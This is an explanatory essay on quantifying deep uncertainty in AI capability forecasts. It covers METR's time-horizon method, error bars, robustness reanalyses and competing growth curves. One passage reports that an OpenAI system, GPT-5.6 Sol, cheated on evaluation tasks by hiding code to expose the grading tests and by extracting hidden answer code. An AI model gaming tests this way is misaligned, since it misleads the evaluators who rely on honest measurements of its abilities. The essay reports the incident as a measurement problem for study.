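# Quantifying deep uncertainty in forecasts of AI capability

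## What makes uncertainty about AI progress deep

A forecast of AI capability is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, or about when they will first be able to do a particular thing. Governments, companies and research funders plan around these forecasts, but forecasters disagree by decades. Some of the disagreement comes from problems that statisticians know how to handle, such as small samples and noisy measurements. The rest arises because forecasters disagree about which model of AI progress is right, and the evidence that would settle the question may arrive only after the decisions that depend on it. Policy analysts call this condition deep uncertainty. They developed the idea for problems such as climate change, and how well it fits AI depends on what one is trying to forecast.

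### What forecasters try to predict

A capability trajectory is the path of some measure of AI capability over calendar time. A prominent measure is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks, often by timing them. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR estimates this length by fitting a curve to the system's successes and failures. An 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. The doubling time is the calendar time the horizon takes to double.

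A five-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an AI system can work alone, since AI systems usually finish much faster. A manager still can't hand over every task shorter than five hours, because the system fails at some of them and certain kinds of work are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The figure also applies to only one kind of task. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

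A composite capability index merges results from many tests into one number, so that analysts can compare systems that never took the same tests. It can cover a wider range of skills than a time horizon, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Analysts have to go back to the tests to find out whether a ten-point gain is large or small.

Many surveys and prediction markets collect forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

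### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to a future outcome, such as a 30% probability (an invented figure) that by the end of 2030 an AI system will succeed at half of all month-long software tasks. Published forecasts are often less direct about any given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models under human direction, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. That median implies a probability below 50% for 2030 but doesn't specify how far below.

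A projection is what follows from a model if the model's assumptions hold. In its original paper, METR extended the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubled every six to seven months, and projected that the horizon would reach 167 working hours, about a month of human labour, in 2030. The calculation did not estimate how likely the trend was to continue, and in the nine months after publication horizons grew about sixfold, far faster than the trend.

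A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future that does not imply how likely that future is. In Take-Off, a scenario from the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, while developers race one another and neglect safety. In Slow Burn, another scenario from the report, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Both belong to a scenario family, a set designed to cover contrasting outcomes of the same uncertainties. The office declined to estimate how likely any scenario in the family was.

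In practice, people don't always keep projections and forecasts separate. Someone who quotes METR's 2030 date without its condition turns a projection into a forecast with an unstated probability close to one.

### One growth curve and four ways to get it wrong

Suppose the time horizon H grows by steady doubling:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon today, t is the number of months from now and D is the doubling time in months. The Government Office for Science, drawing on METR's measurements, puts the horizon at 12 hours as of February 2026. The horizon needs 3.8 more doublings to reach 167 hours. If each doubling takes seven months, that will take just under 27 months, until spring 2028.

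Individual systems would scatter around this curve by chance even if the formula were exactly right on average. For example, one training run might turn out better than its developers hoped, and another system might be released three months late. More research into the trend would not remove this scatter.

Measurement error enters the forecast through H₀. METR puts its historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 6 hours, the month-long horizon arrives one doubling, or seven months, later. If the true horizon was 24 hours, it arrives seven months earlier. The error is larger for recent systems. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about eleven times the bottom, a gap of about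 two years of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of the numbers in a given model. The obvious example here is the doubling time, D. Sixfold growth in nine months corresponds to a doubling time of about three and a half months, and if that pace continues, the curve reaches 167 hours in spring 2027 instead of spring 2028. Nine months of data is not enough to show whether the faster pace will last.

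Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which model, curve shape or set of causes is right. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from seven months, the horizon reaches 167 hours in 23 months, instead of 27 with a constant doubling time. Measurement error would easily hide that difference. But the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total of 70 months, so this curve goes to infinity at the end of 2031, when the steady exponential reaches about six years of human work. Growth could also follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100 hours. At 12 hours, such a curve is still growing at almost nine-tenths of its initial rate, so it looks much like an exponential, but it never reaches 167 hours. An error bar calculated by assuming exponential growth does not account for either of the other two curves.

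### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) drew a related distinction between probabilities according to their basis. The chance of throwing a six follows from the make-up of the die. The chance that a building burns down comes from counting fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method, because his situation is too unlike any other for him to count cases, so he must rely on an estimate. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Whether AI will take over most AI research by 2030 is uncertain in this second sense. Knight allowed that the difference is one of degree, since anyone who defines similarity loosely enough can find cases to count. Forecasters sometimes do this by grouping AI with past technologies.

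In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) described knowledge of the future as "fluctuating, vague and uncertain". In a passage quoted by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, he said that roulette was not uncertain in his sense and that the weather was only moderately so. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability for the price of copper twenty years ahead or the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete. According to *Risk and uncertainty* (Dow, 2019), Keynes regarded measurable risk as the special case and uncertainty as the general one, with many degrees in between.

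The modern definition is more specific about what is missing. For Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right model of the forces that shape the future
- the probabilities of the model's inputs
- how to value the possible outcomes

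A policymaker faces deep uncertainty about AI progress if two competent groups of modellers favour different models and neither can persuade the other, even if one group is right.

Lempert and colleagues argue that analysts can defend what they include in a model and what they leave out when they can repeatedly compare its predictions with events. They cannot do this for the distant future, so a critic can always point to a missing factor that might prove decisive. Their example is World3, the computer model behind the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*. In World3, the economy tended to collapse as resources ran short. Economists objected that the model left out prices, which rise when a resource becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it or find a substitute. More accurate numbers in World3's equations would not have answered that objection.

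Lempert and colleagues had decades in mind, but their argument can still apply to forecasts for 2030 because it depends less on the number of years than on how many times a forecast can be checked in that period. Every major release tests projections of next year's time horizon, but a claim about what happens after AI systems take over AI research can't be tested until they do.

In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) grade uncertainty on a scale from determinism, the unattainable case of knowing everything exactly, to total ignorance, in which people do not know what they do not know. Between these ends are three levels. Statistical uncertainty can be described adequately with probabilities. In scenario uncertainty, analysts can name a range of outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to say how probable each one is. In recognised ignorance, even the basis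 for constructing scenarios is weak. Analysts commonly make the mistake of reporting only statistical uncertainty, which assumes that the model's equations are roughly right and that its data represent the circumstances in which people will use it. Walker and colleagues also distinguish lack of knowledge, which research may reduce, from inherent variability, which it may not. They note that research sometimes increases uncertainty by revealing unsuspected complications.

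### Why AI is a hard case

The record of AI progress is short. METR's series goes back only to GPT-2, from 2019, and the original paper used about 170 tasks, few of them long enough to challenge later systems. AI tests generally have this problem. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Forecasters then have to switch to a new test, so a ten-year trajectory has to combine results from several tests that each cover a short period.

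Forecasts depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In the survey with the median of 2047, respondents were also asked when AI would have automated all human labour, and the median answer was 2116. The second question also requires that employers actually deploy the machines, but 69 years is still a very large gap. Differences in framing can move the answers by another ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Better definitions would not settle the whole dispute, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

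The time horizon is a more solid measure for tasks of a few hours, but it has the same problem at long lengths. Writing for METR in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors asked what a three-year horizon would mean. It might describe a system that can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or one that can do the whole project unaided. METR's tasks involve no exchanges with people, so the data don't support one reading over the other.

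Another source of uncertainty is feedback, because AI systems already help with the research that produces their successors. If that help grows large enough, it will speed up progress, and the old growth rate will no longer be a reliable guide because this effect was weak in most of the past data. The strength of the feedback is a structural question, though modellers often express it as a number. The AI Futures timelines model, a simulation of AI progress, has a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. According to the same METR author, changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of the model's "Automated Coder", a system able to take over the coding work of an AI project, anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for setting it.

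The example shows that the border between parameter and structural uncertainty depends partly on how a modeller formulates the model. Adding parameters does not solve the problem. As Walker and colleagues explain, a simple model leaves out causes, while a complicated one may match past data closely even though there are too few data to determine its many parameters.

Some inputs to forecasts of AI progress are less uncertain. Sarma and colleagues say that trends in computing power and the regular improvement of AI models with scale have real predictive value. But too few AGI forecasts have reached their target dates for anyone to check whether events that forecasters give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

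### Can one always name a probability?

Subjective Bayesians hold that a forecaster can name a probability despite all this, even without a class of similar cases to count. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed this view in the twentieth century. It treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, which her choices between bets reveal. A forecaster might, for example, choose between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if AI can do month-long software projects by the end of 2030, and the second if she draws a red ball from an urn of a hundred balls. She will probably prefer the bet on AI if only one ball is red, but she will prefer the urn if ninety-nine are. Somewhere in between she has no preference, and the share of red balls at that point is her probability. Her probabilities for different events must also obey the rules of probability, because otherwise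 someone could lead her into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

Even critics see the appeal of assigning probabilities. Lempert and colleagues, who reject formal decision analysis for the far future, grant that where its assumptions hold, it is the only logically consistent basis for choosing. Knight conceded that the factory owner forms a view of how likely his own estimate is to be correct, and acts on it. A minister who refuses to give a probability for AGI by 2030 and spends nothing on preparing for it has arguably revealed that they consider it unlikely.

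The opposing view is that such probabilities exist but that some rest on too little evidence. Knight described two men in front of an urn. One knows only that it holds red and black balls, while the other knows how many there are of each. If the first man has to bet, he must treat the colours as equally likely. Suppose the second man knows that there are equal numbers of each. Both men then say 50%, although the second has more evidence for it. Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, called this difference weight. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always increases the weight. Some who share this worry would have the first man give a probability range instead of a single number.

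A Bayesian can answer that the difference shows up once someone starts drawing balls. After ten reds in a row, with each ball put back, the first man revises his estimate a long way and the second keeps his, because he has counted the balls. The first man's ignorance was already represented in the probabilities he gave to each possible mixture. This answer works well for urns, because anyone can list the possible mixtures. For AI progress it requires a list of the possible models, with a probability for each, and Lempert and colleagues objected that nobody can complete that list. The Bayesian will set some probability aside for models that no one has thought of, but how much to set aside and what those models would predict are again matters of judgement with very little evidence behind them.

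## How uncertain the measured starting point is

Every projection of the time horizon starts from a measured value, the H₀ of the growth formula. METR derives it from 1,000 to 2,000 pass-or-fail results, and several choices in how it does so can each change the value by a third or more. The published error bars account for only some of these choices.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

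The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are very short software tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and five are long research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. An AI system attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail.

METR also needs a human time for each task. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so successful attempts of two hours and eight hours give a human time of four hours. Some tasks have no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, and for these METR relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts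 the share of such tasks at 29%.

METR then assumes that a system's chance of success falls with the logarithm of task length along an S-shaped logistic curve:

p(t) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's human time, and h and β are two numbers that METR fits separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to tasks from large families, because tasks in the same family resemble one another. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a task that is alone in its family.

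Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% horizon the bracket equals one quarter, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply a β of about 0.6, and at that slope the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

### What the interval covers

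METR calculates its 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. The bootstrap draws task families from the suite at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks in the same way, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

Drawing whole families and tasks matters because repeated attempts at one task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, a system would get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of tasks. The actual share is 83%. Eight passes on one task are therefore much weaker evidence than one pass on each of eight tasks.

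The interval shows how far the horizon might have moved if METR had written a different set of tasks of the same kind. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. But the bootstrap treats the human times as exact, the logistic curve as correct and the marking as fair, and it can't represent kinds of work that the suite doesn't contain. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. Neither objection, if correct, would widen the intervals, because they take the tasks and the human times as given.

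### Claude Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

The 12-hour starting point in the earlier example was METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human completion times are more often guesses.

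In March 2026 Alexander Barry published a note for METR on how much the horizons depend on the analysis. He focused on Opus 4.6 because it was at the top of METR's chart, and the fewest tasks constrain the curve there.

METR had just corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalized large values of β (a common technique called regularization) and so made every curve slightly too flat. Strong systems pass most of the suite, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made their horizons too long. The horizons of weak systems came out too short. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

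The logistic curve causes a similar problem even when there is no mistake. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the system achieves 90%, the observed failures are so improbable that the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. Barry demonstrated this by replacing every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this made Opus 4.6's results strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because a steeper curve now fitted the data.

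Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates, some with a different formula and some with no fixed formula. Among the reasonable ones, estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. To see which predicted best, he left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining data and compared its predictions with the results for the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI systems had the lowest error on both measures he used. Nguyen and Fithian later compared it with METR's separate slopes on twelve measures, and the single slope did better on eleven. Barry's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 with this curve, almost a third below the headline number.

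About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, so a developer could have trained on them. For most systems, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench tasks. On one of those tasks, Opus 4.6 always succeeded where the previous version, Opus 4.5, had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of optimisation problem. If so, a few tasks that happened to suit Opus 4.6 added almost five hours to its horizon.

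Barry was least sure about the human times. He estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Random errors of this size bias the results, because the tasks with the longest measured times tend to be ones whose times came out too high. A system that solves them therefore looks more capable than it is.

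Barry used two methods to estimate the effect. First, he capped all task lengths at eight hours, which reduced recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Second, he added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed as the noise grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, a reduction of 36%. The extrapolation is unreliable because no data exist with less noise than the original. He could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

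| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| One slope for all AI systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

Barry points out that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the published interval. However, most of the changes he tried lower the 50% horizon, and several could apply together. Combining two of them brings the estimate almost exactly to the bottom of the interval. The noise correction is too rough to make five hours the best estimate, but 12 hours is still closer to the top than to the middle of the range that reasonable analyses of the same data produce.

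### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An 80% horizon can therefore mean either the length at which a system has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. At 50% the two horizons match, because hard tasks lower the success rate about as much as easy ones raise it. At 80% the random-task horizon is shorter, because an unusually easy task can raise the chance of success by only 20 percentage points, while an unusually hard one can lower it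 by 80. The random-task horizon is also more useful to a manager who has to hand over work without knowing how hard it will be for the system.

An independent Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data in early 2026 found the two versions about ten times apart. It allowed difficulty to vary among tasks of the same length, and estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was above 20. With so much variation, tasks have to be very short before a system can do 80% of them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from early 2025, METR had published an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while the reanalysis gave 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute for random tasks.

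METR's researchers agreed that the random-task version is the right one but did not accept that their figures were ten times too high. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length together, including the unusually hard ones, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon, even though the formula has no separate term for it.

They also suspected that some of the variation came from errors in the human times. If an expert guesses two hours for a task that takes eight, the task looks unusually hard for its length. One statistician who works with METR built a Bayesian model that treated guessed times separately from measured ones. His 80% horizons for recent systems, also for random tasks, were about twice as long as METR's. The researcher who did the reanalysis accepted that treating the human times as uncertain would probably narrow the gap.

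METR's data can't determine the size of the gap, because the 80% horizon is hardly a separate measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard ends of the suite independently. METR has pointed out that improving on tasks a system usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than the entire suite contains.

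### At the edge of the test suite

A test suite can put an upper limit on a system's ability only if it includes tasks that the system reliably fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR struggled to say how capable Opus 4.6 was because it solved some of METR's hardest tasks. No task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, METR's formula still gives Opus 4.6 a 37% chance of solving a 30-hour task. The data end well before the curve nears zero, and beyond 30 hours its shape comes from the logistic formula.

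The intervals widened as systems approached this edge. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper bound was less than five times the lower bound, compared with more than twelve times for Opus 4.6 three months later.

In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. The interval is proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but the measurement is no more trustworthy, because resampling the same tasks can't show how a system would do on a 50-hour task when the suite has none.

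GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system that METR (2026) evaluated in June, raised a different problem, because it cheated more often than any public system METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts:

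- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours.

Counting cheating as failure can understate a system's ability, because the system might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the system credit for something other than doing the task. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, which helps explain why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. The amount of cheating may also depend on how METR words its instructions.

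METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge a single system when direct measurement fails, but the conclusion about Sol can't serve as an independent test of the trend because it relies partly on that trend.

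In November 2026, METR published updated measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks far longer than those in the earlier suite, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The update also includes open-ended tasks, on which AI systems did worse. METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks can restore an upper limit on the horizon, but they don't remove the other errors. Timing people is harder on a task of several weeks than on one of several hours, and judgements of open-ended work depend on who is judging.

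### Which errors shift the trend and which bend it

Some errors multiply every horizon by about the same factor, which shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its growth rate. For example, using the arithmetic mean instead of METR's geometric mean would make the human times about 25% longer. If that increase were the same for all tasks, every horizon would rise by 25%, and a projection with a seven-month doubling time would reach any given horizon just over two months earlier. Timing faster engineers would lower the trend, as long as they were faster by the same factor on short and long tasks. Errors that systems share also partly cancel when METR compares two systems, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than either horizon alone.

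Errors in the longest tasks change the slope of the trend, because only the newest systems' horizons depend heavily on those tasks. Noise in the human task times had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, and leaving out the public tasks affected Opus 4.6 far more than other systems. The regularization mistake made the trend look steeper than it was, because it lowered the horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones.

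Errors in measured horizons can have a large effect on estimates of recent growth. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours fourteen months later, which implies a doubling time of 3.4 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes and the figure for o1 was right, the doubling time was 4.7 months.

The long-run doubling time is much less sensitive, even to errors that grow with task length, because METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured human times. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

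The trend can also bend in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted unseen results better. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly changes the horizon estimates for systems from the GPT-4 era, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they warn that difficulty could again level off, or rise unusually steeply, for tasks longer than those in the suite.

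It is less clear whether the gap between tests and real work stays constant or grows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, well below METR's figure for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. If horizons on real work were always shorter by the same factor, projections would only be too early by a fixed amount of time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the gap is widening every month, which would mean the measured growth rate is too high for real work. OpenAI's data leave room for doubt, because the task lengths are estimates and success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished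 models. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore account for some of the widening.

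## How the choice of curve changes the projection

To extrapolate the time horizon, an analyst chooses a window, which is the stretch of past data the curve has to match, and a shape, which is the formula that continues the curve beyond the data. METR's measurements allow a wider range of windows and shapes than its chart suggests. For a target a year or two away, the choice of window can move the projected date by more than a year. For distant targets, the choice of shape can determine whether the projection gives a date in this decade or no date at all.

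### Three windows, three dates

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the 50% horizon. The horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. METR assumed exponential growth and used the same task suite for all three, so they differ only in how far back the data go.

The table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which the horizon must double 3.8 times to grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to a work-month of 167 hours. It also includes a target of 125 years of human work, which takes 14.3 doublings to reach and has served as a threshold for a system that could take over the coding at an AI company.

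| Data used | Doubling time | Time to one work-month | Time to 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days (January 2027) | 3.5 years (mid-2029) |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days (June 2027) | 5.1 years (spring 2031) |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days (February 2028) | 7.7 years (autumn 2033) |

A factor-of-two error in the starting value moves each of these dates by one doubling time. But an error in the doubling time accumulates with each remaining doubling, so it moves later dates more. Switching from the shortest window to the longest delays the work-month horizon by 410 days and the 125-year horizon by more than four years.

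The three doubling times predate METR's March 2026 correction, which made the trend a little flatter, so the dates in the table are probably slightly too early. The 12-hour starting point already includes the correction.

Published error bars don't include uncertainty about which window of data to fit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on how far AI could speed up its own development, cites METR's 95% intervals for the doubling time, which are 162 to 223 days for the data since 2019 and 107 to 161 days for the data since 2023. For 3.8 doublings, the first interval gives a wait of 615 to 847 days and the second gives 407 to 612 days, so the two ranges don't overlap. Each interval measures the uncertainty in the slope within one window and doesn't help decide which window the future will resemble.

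That depends on why growth sped up. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses the data since 2023 because that is when people have applied leading AI systems to research. This suits its purpose, but someone forecasting the 2030s might prefer the longer record. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip, had many periods of faster or slower growth that did not last. METR's original paper suggested that the recent pace might not last either, because developers had begun training AI systems to carry out long sequences of actions, and the gains might be a one-time boost that ends once the easy improvements are gone.

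### Why the past data fit several shapes

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which assumes exponential growth. Its original paper compared this with a linear curve, which adds the same number of minutes every year, and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR reports that the exponential fitted the systems released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than either. It objects to an S-shaped logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

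*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve and puts its inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, at 6 June 2025. It concludes that a plateau soon is at least plausible. It suggests that gains from larger models and more data had already levelled off, while rapid improvements in reasoning, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, kept overall capability rising for a while. The paper presents the date as an estimate rather than a forecast, because it had too few data to test the curve on systems outside the fit.

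Later measurements count against this curve. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizon instead of its logarithm, so the few longest horizons largely determine the result. An S-curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes near GPT-5 levels off below five hours. The lower end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, well above that ceiling. Horizons could still plateau at a much higher level.

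The Bayesian reanalysis of February 2026, discussed earlier for its two versions of the 80% horizon, compared four shapes directly. It used a model from educational testing, in which the chance that an AI system succeeds at a task is

p = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability follows a trend over release dates, and each system can lie somewhat above or below it. METR first estimates a horizon for every system and then fits a trend to the horizons, whereas this model estimates the task parameters, the abilities and the trend together.

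The researcher tried four trends for ability. A linear trend corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic one to growth that keeps speeding up. A power law can bend either way, but in practice it bent upwards. The fourth trend levelled off. All four matched the data up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) almost equally well, with predictive scores at most about 6 points apart, but their projections were very different. The levelling trend almost never reached a horizon of one work-month, while the other three eventually reach any horizon. For a 125-year horizon at 80% success on randomly chosen tasks, an equal mix of the quadratic and the power law gave an average date of about April 2031.

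One of METR's researchers replied that data going back to 2019 should distinguish better between the curves. He expected the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When the researcher who did the reanalysis added the older data, the largest difference in scores fell to about 3 points. The longer series had a visible bend in 2024 that no single smooth curve followed well. An exponential that switched to a faster rate around the release of o1 might have done better, but the researcher did not test one. The same bend can look like steady acceleration or a single change of speed, so it is hard to choose the time window and the type of curve separately.

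The predictive score measures how well a model would have predicted each result from all the others. The method estimates the probability the model would have given to each actual result if it had not seen that result, then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. A gap of 6 points spread over thousands of results makes almost no difference to a typical prediction. A second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It was 0.067 for all four shapes.

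These scores were unlikely to distinguish between the curve shapes. If one of GPT-5's results is hidden, its other results still show how capable it is, so the trend across systems hardly affects the prediction. A more relevant test would hide the results of every system released after a certain date and predict them from the results of earlier systems. Even that would test the curves only a few months or a year ahead.

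Two curves can differ by a term that is tiny within the range of the data and enormous outside it. Suppose one curve is a steady exponential and the other adds an extra 0.1t² doublings after t years. After one year the second curve is 7% higher, which is far too little to detect when the error bars span a factor of two in each direction. After five years it is almost six times as high, and after ten years about a thousand times.

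titotal found a real case of this in METR's early data. He fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and could see no important difference in how well they matched the past. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves for the 80% horizon, each with a plausible story attached, and read off when they would reach two thresholds:

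| Curve and its story | 1.5 work-months | 10 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

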